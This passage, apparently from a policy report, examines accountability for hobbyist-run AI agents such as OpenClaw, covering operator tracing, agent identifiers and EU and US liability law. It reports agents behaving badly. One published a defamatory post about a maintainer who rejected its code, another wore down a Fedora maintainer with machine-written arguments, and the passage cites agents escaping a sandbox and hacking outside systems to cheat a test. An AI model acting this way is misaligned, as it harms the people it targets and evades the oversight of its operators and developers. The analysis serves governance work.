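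Later work adds detail but does not settle who would certify a hobbyist. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) asks governments to support standards for identifiers that show which developer is accountable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents, unlike human representatives, can automatically record everything they do, but that they work too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each running copy of an agent an identifier, logging every handover between agents, and deciding in advance who is responsible for what. It is written for organisations, which can divide those duties among their staff, whereas a hobbyist holds every role and can also delete the log.

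### An agent with no host and no provider

When an operator runs OpenClaw on a home computer with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, no hosting platform or model provider can close a port or cancel a key. The prompts also stay in the home, which improves privacy and is a common reason to choose this setup.

Memory limits the size of the model a hobbyist can run at home. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learned in training. In a common compressed form, each parameter takes half a byte, so a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes, plus room for the conversation, and fits on a good home computer. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer has.

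The best open-weight models in late 2026 are only some months behind the best commercial ones, but they tend to be large. A hobbyist with ordinary hardware has to use a smaller model, which can still read mail, run commands and write a convincing message. But it makes more mistakes over a long job, such as inventing package names, and is probably easier to fool with a hostile email. Switching from a commercial provider to a local model can therefore make an agent more dangerous to its well-meaning owner.

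An operator can use the larger open-weight models without buying the hardware, either by renting a powerful server, where the host sees only the traffic, or by paying one of the many companies that run these models for others. Because any company can download the same models, an operator banned by one seller can look for another with looser rules. A commercial provider's refusal therefore delays access to an ability for some months, until an open model catches up, and for somewhat longer on home hardware.

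An agent running on a home computer still needs other people's services to affect anyone outside the house. Its email provider can limit how many messages it sends, and GitHub can close its account. Neither company can see the model or the computer it runs on, so each has to judge the agent by what its account does.

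## Tracing an agent to the person who runs it

A site can close an agent's account without learning who runs the agent, and the person the agent harmed usually knows even less. In February 2026, an agent attacked a volunteer programmer by name, and nobody could find its operator. Three months later, an agent was found using the account of a long-standing contributor to Fedora, a free operating system. The account's owner was known, but nobody could be sure he was the one using it.

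### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, the Python plotting library. He found a way to make part of it slightly faster and wrote the idea up as a first task for new programmers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that the description and speed tests took him longer than the code would have, but he wanted a beginner to learn from the task.

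On 10 February, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted the code as a pull request, a proposed change that maintainers can accept or refuse. In the description, crabby-rathbun (2026) offered to replace one function with another wherever the swap was safe. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile, which suggested a link to OpenClaw. The account's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh closed the request, citing the website, because matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code and had reserved this task for people.

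The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, researched Shambaugh and published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". *Incident 1373*, in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the post to 11 February. The agent linked to the post under the closed pull request. It then listed its next steps in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). These included watching whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down" and appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers. The agent later apologised but left the original post online.

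Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog. Ars Technica then published an article containing fake, AI-generated quotes attributed to him, and retracted it. The maintainers would have rejected the code anyway, because they had decided that the speed gain varied too much between machines to be worthwhile.

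### The search for the operator

The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reprints a later post in Shambaugh's series, in which he asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether the one that published the hit piece was theirs. The operator could prove they controlled one of the agent's accounts, without revealing their name, by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from that account.

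A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The account had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. These hours are good evidence that software was doing the work, but they don't show what instructions it had.

The agent's own statements did not help identify its operator either. In a single comment, it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop wasting tokens on arguments with maintainers and that it had deployed itself.

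The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, and Shambaugh passed on their account in a post that the AI Incident Database carries. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. OpenClaw ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data away from the agent. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

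According to the operator, the agent's job was to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. It scheduled its own work and kept a blog so the operator could read about its progress instead of receiving messages. When it mentioned a maintainer's comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The operator says their only reply to the agent's report of the angry reaction was "you should act more professional", and the agent kept running.

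The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, a file that sets out an OpenClaw agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to edit the file. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

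### How much of the story is certain

The pull request, the posts and their times are public. The description of the machine, the models and the instructions comes only from the operator, who could have made it up. A personality file on the agent's blog matched the operator's, apart from a few missing lines at the end, but this is weak evidence because the operator could also post to that blog.

Shambaugh, who was the target, judged it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, 20% likely that an operator ordered or approved it, and 5% likely that a person was pretending to be an agent. The speed of the long posts supports the first explanation, because a person could not have researched and written them that fast. So does the fact that the agent attacked nobody else. But the operator could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours.

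The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the operator wasn't paying attention, a default that required approval before publishing might have prevented the attack, although someone who writes "dont ask me" might have turned that default off. No default would have stopped an operator who ordered the attack.

### Who could have intervened

| Step | Who could have acted | Possible action | Why it might have failed |
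|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acquires a combative personality | OpenClaw | Ask the operator to approve each edit to the file | The operator may have written the lines |
| It submits code | matplotlib, through GitHub | Refuse the code, as Shambaugh did | The refusal prompted the attack |
| It researches Shambaugh and drafts the post | The provider of the model in use | Refuse to write it | Another model might agree |
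| It publishes the post | OpenClaw | Ask the operator first | The operator didn't want questions |
| The post stays online | GitHub, which hosted the blog | Hide the post or freeze the account | GitHub would have to judge a dispute about facts |
| Shambaugh looks for the operator | GitHub, the model providers and any company that rented out the machine | Pass on a message | Shambaugh could identify only GitHub |

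A tool registry would probably have made no difference, because the agent worked through GitHub's own command-line program and nothing suggests that a malicious skill was involved.

Switching providers hid the agent's history better than it hid the attack on Shambaugh. The model that wrote the post had to be given his name and the material about him, so its provider could have refused the request without knowing anything else. Shambaugh says ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites. But an agent could ask for "a firm reply to discrimination", which sounds more acceptable than an attack on a volunteer.

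GitHub was in the best position to help because it hosted the pull request and the blog, and it must have had an email address for the account. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the account so the public record would survive.

### The Fedora case

On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's quality assurance, wrote to a contributor whose account had been behaving erratically. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), an article from the Linux news site LWN, reports he had found that the account had assigned dozens of bug reports to itself and closed others with comments that only repeated the problem.

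A related GitHub account had proposed a change to Anaconda, Fedora's installer, that seemed unrelated to the bug the account claimed it would fix. When a maintainer objected, the account kept replying with machine-written justifications until the maintainer gave in. Two of the agent's changes went out in a new version of Anaconda before the team reversed them, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*.

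The contributor replied that someone had stolen his credentials and that he had not been running the agent. Later that day, someone writing in his name claimed to have regained access and named a GitHub account as his real one. Williamson pointed out that this account was an hour old and that the messages did not sound like the contributor's earlier ones. Williamson could not tell whether the contributor had recovered a stolen account, had run the agent all along, or was still locked out while a thief answered his email.

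The account's history could not show who was behind the suspicious activity. The account dated back to at least 2016, long before such agents existed, and the activity began only on 7 April. A valid login shows that someone has the password or an open session, but not whether that person is the owner or a thief, or whether a program is acting for either of them. Whoever wrote the contributor's messages offered a code word to mark anything the contributor had personally checked, but posted it on a public mailing list, where anyone could copy it. A video call with a colleague who knew him would have been better evidence.

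Williamson found nothing plainly malicious. Martin Kolman of the Anaconda team was still worried, because the attacker behind the backdoor discovered in the compression tool xz in 2024 had also started with harmless changes that earned the maintainers' trust.

Fedora's existing policy on AI contributions makes the human contributor accountable and requires disclosure. As It's FOSS points out, the policy could not work when the named contributor had not made the contribution. Fedora turned to account security instead. In *Should we require 2FA for provenpackagers?*, gotmax23 proposed mandatory two-factor login for the volunteers with the widest access to Fedora's packages, 59 of whom, out of 114, had not set it up. The steering committee approved the rule, and Fedora (2026) gave existing members until 24 September to comply.

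The rule closes a gap, but it probably would not have stopped this agent. Much of its activity took place on Fedora's bug tracker and on GitHub, which have separate logins. If the contributor was running the agent himself, a second factor would have made no difference.

Fedora removed the account from its groups so it could no longer reassign or close bugs. The related GitHub account is also gone, and its comments now appear under "ghost", GitHub's placeholder for deleted users. This makes it hard to reconstruct what the agent did on GitHub. Freezing an account while leaving its name and history visible would stop an agent just as well and preserve the evidence.

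### What receiving platforms require now

GitHub's terms of service, in force since 27 April 2026, ban accounts that bots register. They allow a "machine account" for automated tasks if a human sets it up, accepts the terms, provides a valid email address and takes responsibility for the account's actions. Several people may direct such an account, but its owner remains responsible. Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one.

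A free account doesn't need a real name, and the account rules don't require the owner to tell other users that the account is automated. An agent like Rathbun can therefore follow these rules while its operator stays unknown to everyone it deals with.

GitHub has also given projects more control over who can submit code. In February, it announced that projects could accept pull requests only from collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it let projects limit how many requests an outsider can have open at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that requests from a person's AI agent count towards that person's limit. In August, GitHub let organisations set one limit for all their projects (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*,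 2026).

These limits reduce the number of requests that volunteers have to review. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023, and now merge more than 90 million a month. But the limits would not have affected Rathbun, which needed only one request to start the dispute. They also don't stop an agent from sending a single request to each of hundreds of projects, although GitHub is exploring ways to prevent that. GitHub plans to let some contributors past the limit automatically, based on signs of trust such as the age of their account, which would also benefit a thief who took over a ten-year-old account.

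Individual projects have stricter rules about AI:

- **NumPy's *AI Policy*** bans agents from submitting code on their own. It also tells contributors not to let AI speak for them, except for translation and grammar.
- **The Carpentries**, which teaches computing skills to researchers, bans all contributions by agents and calls them a significant security risk.
- **Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools*** lets maintainers close unhelpful contributions whether or not AI produced them, and block people who keep sending them.

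Staff at Red Hat, which sponsors Fedora, are adding questions to pull request forms about whether AI wrote the code and, if so, what the prompt was, according to RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026). They want transparency and do not intend to block AI-written code.

A ban or a disclosure form works only if contributors are honest or maintainers can recognise an agent. Shambaugh could apply matplotlib's rule easily because the agent's website identified it as an agent.

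### What an agent identifier would contain

Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to identify themselves and make their owners traceable, with platforms obliged to enforce them. For a hobbyist's agent, the identifier that Chan and colleagues propose could be a short public record, linked from each account the agent uses:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent number | 4821 | Connects the agent's accounts and any complaints |
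| Framework | OpenClaw | Shows which developers to tell about a fault |
| Supervision | Acts without approval of each step | Tells people that nobody may have read a message |
| Issuer | The code site | Shows who can verify the record |
| Operator | Contact details held by the issuer | Lets the issuer reach the operator without publishing a name |
| Report and stop | A link to a form | Lets people complain or ask for a pause |

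A receiving platform would be the simplest issuer of agent labels. GitHub already has an email address for the owner of each machine account, so it would mainly need to add a visible label and a way to write to the owner. But an agent that used ten sites would need ten labels. A separate issuer could cover all the sites if they agreed to recognise it, and OpenClaw could offer to register each new agent during setup. A model provider would be a poor choice because an operator can switch providers in the middle of a job.

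A site can use a digital signature to check an identifier that a separate issuer has assigned to an agent. The issuer links the identifier to a public key, and the agent keeps the matching private key. When the agent opens an account, the site sends it a random number to sign and checks the signature with the public key. Someone who copies "agent 4821" into a profile can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

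Some of the technical groundwork for tracing agents exists. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024 and formed a working group in 2025 to help websites authenticate bots. A signature shows only which key signed the request, so an attacker who steals an agent's key can pose as that agent.

Sites would still have to decide what to do about agents without an identifier, which they often can't tell from people. They could give every new account without an identifier the same low limits as a new identifier. If one of these accounts turned out to be run by an agent, the site could freeze the account until the owner registered the agent.

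### One complaint, from victim to operator

Suppose Omar runs agent 4821 and has registered it with a code site. The agent publishes a post on that site claiming that Dana, who maintains a small library, takes bribes to reject code. The complaint could proceed as follows:

1. Dana follows the link on the agent's label. She identifies the post, explains what is false and asks for its removal.
2. The site confirms that agent 4821 published the post. It stops the agent from posting for 24 hours and forwards the complaint to Omar without Dana's email address.
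3. Omar reads the agent's transcript, deletes the post and tells the agent not to write about people. His reply reaches Dana as a message from "the operator of agent 4821".
4. If Omar doesn't answer within the 24 hours, the site hides the post, keeps the account frozen and preserves its history.
5. If Dana wants to sue, she asks a court to order the site to disclose what it knows about Omar.

Pausing the agent matters more than forwarding the complaint. Rathbun's operator already knew that people were angry and did little about it, so a forwarded complaint might have achieved nothing. Pausing first also risks less harm, since a day's silence rarely hurts an operator but a false accusation can spread widely in a day.

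The site can stop the agent only on its own pages. To stop it elsewhere, the issuer could publish a notice that OpenClaw would check before each public action. Omar could remove that check, but he would have little reason to if his agent had misbehaved by accident.

People could also abuse the complaint form, and an agent could submit it hundreds of times. The site could let each person trigger only one automatic pause, lift the pause when the operator gives a reasonable answer, and have staff review any further complaints. Small sites may not have the staff for this.

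### The case for anonymity

Shambaugh argues that reputation keeps people honest only if others can connect an action to a person. He warns that one person with a hundred agents could defame thousands of people without anyone finding out who was responsible.

But naming operators can also cause harm. A hobbyist whose agent does something foolish could face thousands of angry strangers. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. He had also invited the operator to contact him anonymously, and the operator later gave an unverified account of how the agent worked. If Shambaugh had insisted on a name, the operator might have stayed silent.

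Tracing agents to their operators is especially risky for dissidents. Someone in a repressive country might run an agent that reposts censored news, and a list connecting agents to real names would help the police find them. A government could demand even a private list, so whoever keeps the list should collect as little as possible, perhaps only a working email address. A victim who goes to court might then learn only an address that the operator no longer uses. That is a real loss for victims, but the site could still hide the post and freeze the account without knowing who runs the agent.

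Operators who intend harm will leave the identifier out or use a stolen one. Identifiers would mainly help with honest operators who don't watch their agents closely. If Rathbun's operator told the truth, they were one of these. The agent had already disclosed what it was, and an identifier would have added a way to reach the operator and pause the agent.

Labels could also exclude agents whose operators are honest about using them. The Carpentries would reject a labelled agent's work however good it was, while an unlabelled agent could pass as a beginner. Bans like this one give operators a reason to hide that they are using agents. Projects still have good reasons for the bans, because reviewing code takes volunteers' time, and an agent could not learn anything from Shambaugh's task that would help the project later.

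Platforms could reduce the disadvantage of disclosing an agent without forcing projects to accept agents. GitHub could put labelled agents' pull requests in a separate queue, which maintainers could open when they had time or switch off. It could also treat hiding an agent as a more serious breach than running one, so that operators who labelled their agents would lose access only to some projects, while those who hid them would risk losing their accounts site-wide.

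## Legal duties of private operators, registries and hosts

Finding the person who runs an agent helps a victim only if the law makes somebody responsible for the damage. Suppose Omar runs OpenClaw on his home computer and installs a free skill for tidying shared documents, which another hobbyist, Ben, published on ClawHub. The skill contains a mistake, and Omar's agent deletes ten years of bird sightings from an online archive that Lena keeps and lets anyone edit. Lena has never heard of Omar, and nobody intended any harm.

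### The EU's AI Act and private use

For operators, registries and hosts in the European Union, the AI Act is an obvious place to look for legal duties. The Act doesn't define an agent, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out. In February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority called for clarification that the Act covers agents like OpenClaw, according to PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open source AI agents as a trojan horse*. The European Commission considers the Act's general definition of an AI system broad enough to cover them.

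Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. *Article 2 Scope* (European Union, 2024) exempts individuals from deployers' duties if they use AI for "a purely personal non-professional activity". Omar's use of his home assistant qualifies, but using it to answer customers would not. The exemption depends on what he uses the agent for, so the harm to Lena does not affect it. *Recital 13* (European Union, 2024), an explanatory passage in the Act, states that a system can affect people other than its deployer but adds no duty to protect them.

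The exemption does not mention providers, and Omar could be one. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even for free or for their own use. Omar can argue that OpenClaw's developers built the system and he only configured it. Someone who had written their own framework would have a weaker case. The Act does not define the line between configuring a system and developing one.

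Being a provider would add little to Omar's duties. The heaviest provider duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 50 is more relevant because it requires providers of systems meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

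The Act exempts AI systems released under free licences from everything except Article 50, the bans in Article 5 and the high-risk rules. OpenClaw's developers may therefore have to build disclosure into the framework, which would provide part of what Shambaugh asked for after the attack on him. Omar could claim the exemption for his own setup only if he released it under a free licence.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider's first task is to list everything an agent does outside its own system, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A hobbyist could hardly complete this list for an agent that can install new tools by itself. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that lawmakers did not have agents in mind when they wrote the Act.

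None of these duties would pay for Lena's archive. The Act lets authorities impose fines but does not give victims a right to damages.

### Free software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties, including supplying products with secure default settings, begin on 11 December 2027. The Act comes closer than any other EU law to requiring the kind of defaults that OpenClaw lacks, but it covers only software supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

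Ben gives his skill away, so he is outside the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). The Commission's *CRA draft guidance*, from March 2026, gives the example of an individual who publishes a free library on a package registry and adds a donation link. In that example, neither the developer nor the registry has any duties under the Act. The Commission adopted the final guidance, which is not legally binding, on 27 July. *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, reports that an individual's free version remains outside the Act even if the same person sells a paid one.

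Ben could become a manufacturer even if he doesn't charge for his skill. Under the draft, donations count as a price if only donors receive security updates, and software counts as commercial if users must provide personal data for advertising. But Ben could charge for technical support to cover his costs, including reasonable living expenses, without becoming a manufacturer.

A skill might also fall outside the Act because the Act defines software as computer code, and some skills contain only written instructions. A skill in plain English can cause an agent to delete a folder as effectively as a script can, but it probably would not count as software under the Act even if Ben sold it.

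| Party | Likely position under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Omar, who uses OpenClaw at home | Outside | None |
| Ben, who gives his skill away | Outside | None |
| Ben, if he sells a skill with scripts | Manufacturer | Secure defaults, repairs and reports |
| The OpenClaw Foundation | Open-source steward | A security policy, cooperation and some reports |
| ClawHub, as a host for other people's skills | Outside | None |
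| A company that sells a computer with OpenClaw installed | Manufacturer | All the requirements, plus checks on OpenClaw |

A steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use, without being its manufacturer. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* explains that an individual cannot be a steward. The OpenClaw Foundation seems to fit the definition because it looks after the project, and companies such as DigitalOcean sell servers with OpenClaw already installed. Its non-profit status should keep it from being a manufacturer, as long as it spends all its earnings after costs on non-profit aims.

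The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to write a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. A steward's reporting duties depend on the help it gives a project. Under the draft guidance, a foundation that only manages a project's brand has no reporting duties. One that runs the project's servers must report severe incidents affecting them, and one that supplies engineers must also report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The European Commission notes that stewards face no fines under the Act.

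A steward's security policy must encourage secure development, but Article 24 does not require the steward to turn on a sandbox. The foundation could comply without changing OpenClaw's defaults, while a company that sold the same software would need to give it secure defaults.

ClawHub's position is more complicated because the Act lists hosting software as a form of support a steward can give. The Act also exempts open repositories and package managers from distributors' duties if they only host software. The draft guidance resolves much of this by assessing each project separately, so a foundation can be the steward of its own framework without becoming the steward of every skill it hosts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* reports that the final version still leaves open whether incidental support makes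 an organisation a steward. Most open-source projects have no steward, according to a working group's white paper described in Heise's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

Rented servers mostly fall under other rules. Orrick explains that the Act does not normally cover software that customers merely access remotely. A separate directive on network security covers medium-sized and larger cloud companies.

### Who would pay for Lena's archive in Europe

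The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless, and it counts software as a product. A missing security update can be a defect. The directive also covers destroyed data, unless the victim used it for professional purposes, so it would cover Lena's bird sightings if she recorded them as a hobby.

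She would have difficulty finding a defendant. The directive excludes free software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably rules out claims against Ben and the OpenClaw Foundation. Omar has not put a product on the market. The draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act also states that information, including "the mere source code of software", is not a product under the directive. A skill made up of written instructions looks even more like information than source code does.

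Lena might have a claim against the company that sold Omar access to the language model, but she would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused her loss. The company would blame Ben's mistake, and perhaps OpenClaw's lack of a sandbox. If a business had built the same free software into a product and sold it to Omar, Lena could claim against that business for a defect in any part of the product.

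Otherwise, Lena would have to rely on national law and prove that somebody was careless. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made this easier, but the Commission withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law from members of the European Parliament, who say recent incidents have exposed gaps. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, says the AI Act is enough. Her argument is about preventing harm by powerful models, and prevention would not help Lena recover her costs.

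Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a company that stores material for its users is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about. It can lose this protection if it learns of the material and fails to act quickly, so ClawHub would be in a much weaker position if Lena's complaint was the tenth about the same malicious skill than if it was the first. Looking for illegal material voluntarily does not forfeit the protection, so a registry need not avoid scanning for fear of losing it. The AI Act leaves the protection intact. An honest mistake like Ben's may not make a skill illegal at all.

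### Careless operators in American law

If everyone lived in the United States, Lena's most natural claim against Omar would be negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Judges sometimes use a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under that test, a person is careless if they skip a precaution whose cost (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *P* × *L*.

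Suppose setting up a sandbox would take Omar an hour, worth $40, and would remove a 1% yearly chance of $10,000 in damage to other people. The expected saving is $100 a year, so leaving the sandbox off is careless. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But under this test, a framework's defaults could affect its users' liability. If OpenClaw turned the sandbox on by default, Omar would spend no time setting it up and would lose only the jobs it blocked, so he would find it harder to justify turning it off.

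Omar could answer that he kept the normal settings, as most people do. In 1932, an American court rejected a similar argument from the owners of two tugboats that missed a storm warning because they had no working radios. Few tugs carried radios, but the court held that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Operators are also asked to acknowledge the risk when they set up OpenClaw, so it would be difficult for Omar to say that he could not have foreseen any.

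Lena would still face obstacles. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, and they disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. Omar may also have no money to pay her.

Criminal law is poorly suited to accidents because, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. Omar asked his agent to tidy documents, and Lena's archive was open to anyone. The case against Omar would look stronger if the agent had found and used a password to get in, but a prosecutor would still have to show that he meant it to. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, but that leaves nobody liable under current law.

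Defamation law also depends on what a person knew or should have known. A private individual who sues normally has to show that the person responsible was at least careless about whether the statement was true, while a public figure has to show that they knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. An operator who never reads what the agent publishes, as the operator in the matplotlib case claimed, could use that as a defence against a public figure, but a private individual could argue that failing to read it was careless. Leaving the post online after a complaint weakens the operator's defence in either case.

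### What protects American registries and hosts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that somebody else supplied. If an agent posts a lie about Lena on GitHub, GitHub is normally safe from a defamation claim even after she complains. Under EU law, GitHub could lose its protection if it ignored the complaint. Section 230 also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so the author of a wrongly deleted skill would have difficulty suing.

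ClawHub could use the same defence if someone sued it for listing Ben's skill. It would have less protection for its own statements, such as a "clean" verdict from its scanner. An operator who relied on that verdict might argue that ClawHub had made a careless claim. If courts accepted that argument, registries that scan skills could face more lawsuits than those that don't.

A framework's developers are also less well protected, because a claim about OpenClaw's missing sandbox concerns their own design. The defence is harder for a model provider to use too, because its own model generates the text. Free-software licences usually disclaim responsibility for damage, but Lena never accepted OpenClaw's licence. She would still have to persuade a court that volunteers who give software away owe a duty of care to strangers.

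### The debate over rogue agents

Most of the pressure to change American law in autumn 2026 came from accidents at large companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had escaped a sandbox and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on a security test. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, adds that Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude had hacked outside systems during exercises. Weil saw plausible grounds for a claim that OpenAI was negligent in using too weak a sandbox and too little monitoring.

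Hugging Face decided not to sue. Its chief executive cited a lack of resources and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing. A volunteer who keeps an archive of bird sightings would have even fewer resources and is unlikely to sue.

The Trump administration nevertheless prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable for what they build was the best guarantee of safety. In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

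Two proposals in Congress would fill some of these gaps. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. It would not help Lena, because deleting entries from an open archive takes no hacking. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That could give Lena a defendant with money, if a court agreed that the model had caused the loss. Both proposals target developers, so they would not change Omar's position.

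State laws on advanced AI rarely apply to hobbyists either. California's, for example, covers developers who train models with enormous amounts of computing power, and Omar only rents access to a model. The reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois also apply only to extreme harm, such as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Several states have used consumer protection law to demand information from OpenAI, but those statutes target companies that mislead customers, and Omar has no customers.

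China's restrictions on OpenClaw likewise applied to state employers, not to hobbyists.

### Arguments about duties for intermediaries

Laws that mostly do not reach Omar and Ben could instead place duties on the registries, frameworks, hosts and model providers that they use. There are few enough of these for an authority to supervise, while nobody can count the operators. They can also prevent more harm than any operator can, since one change to OpenClaw's defaults would affect every new installation, while a judgment against Omar would affect one household. Large hosts and model providers could pay damages and spread the cost over their customers.

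Registries are a harder case because they can supervise their catalogues but often have little money. Making ClawHub or the MCP Registry pay for the harm that other people's tools cause could force it to close, and hobbyists would then get their tools from places with no checks.

A registry that survived having to pay for every harmful skill it left online would have a strong reason to delete too much. ClawHub's safest policy would be to remove everything its final scanner flagged as malicious or suspicious, which in May was 38% of the catalogue. ClawHub gains nothing when Ben publishes a free skill, so it would lose little by rejecting it.

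Expensive duties could also favour large companies, because a small host would have to hire the lawyers and security staff that Amazon already has. The EU's steward rules reduce this advantage by adjusting reporting duties to the kind of support an organisation gives and by ruling out fines. Foundations can therefore afford to comply, but a steward risks little by doing the minimum.

### Legal protection in return for safety defaults

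A middle course would protect a party from damages claims if it adopted a published list of safety defaults. EU law already links responsibility to safeguards in one area. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act banned systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, but only if the provider lacks reasonable measures to prevent such images. A provider's duty to correct misuse depends partly on how it released the system, which gives providers of free software some leeway.

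The offer would appeal most to parties with something to fear from a lawsuit.

| Party | What it would do to earn protection | How attractive the offer is now |
|---|---|---|
| Tool registry | Check publishers' names, scan releases and warn people who installed a removed skill | Weak in the US, where Section 230 already protects it |
| Framework | Turn on a sandbox and require approval before messages to strangers | Moderate, since a negligence claim is possible but untested |
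| Host | Close the control panel's port and answer complaints | Moderate for a company that builds its own image |
| Model provider | Pause an account after a credible complaint | Strong if Congress makes developers liable without fault |
| Operator | Keep the defaults and respond when somebody reports harm | Strong, if the operator has heard of it |

Lawmakers would have to offer American registries money instead, or make part of their existing immunity conditional on adopting the defaults. The second option brings back the risk of closures and excessive removals, unless the conditions are easy to meet. Sending operators a list of revoked skills would take little work, while reviewing every skill by hand would take a lot.

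Lena would give up her claim for damages under this arrangement. Suppose agents damage strangers' property 1,000 times a year and 10% of the victims are fully compensated, so 900 are left with a loss. If the promise of protection led to default settings that prevented 40% of the incidents, there would be 600 victims, all uncompensated. The number of uncompensated victims falls whenever the share of incidents prevented exceeds the share of victims who would otherwise have been paid. These figures are invented, but Hugging Face's decision suggests that few small victims would be paid.

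The comparison changes if some losses are very large, because victims can afford to take those cases to court. Lawmakers could cap protection at a fixed amount per incident. They could also withdraw it from anyone who ignored a complaint, so that Omar would be protected after the first accident but not if he left the agent running after a complaint and it deleted a second archive.

Someone would also have to keep the list of defaults up to date. If lawmakers wrote it into a statute, it could become outdated, as OpenClaw's denylist did, and a framework could keep its protection while leaving a dangerous new feature open. A regulator could revise the list every year after consulting maintainers, and give small projects several months to make each change.
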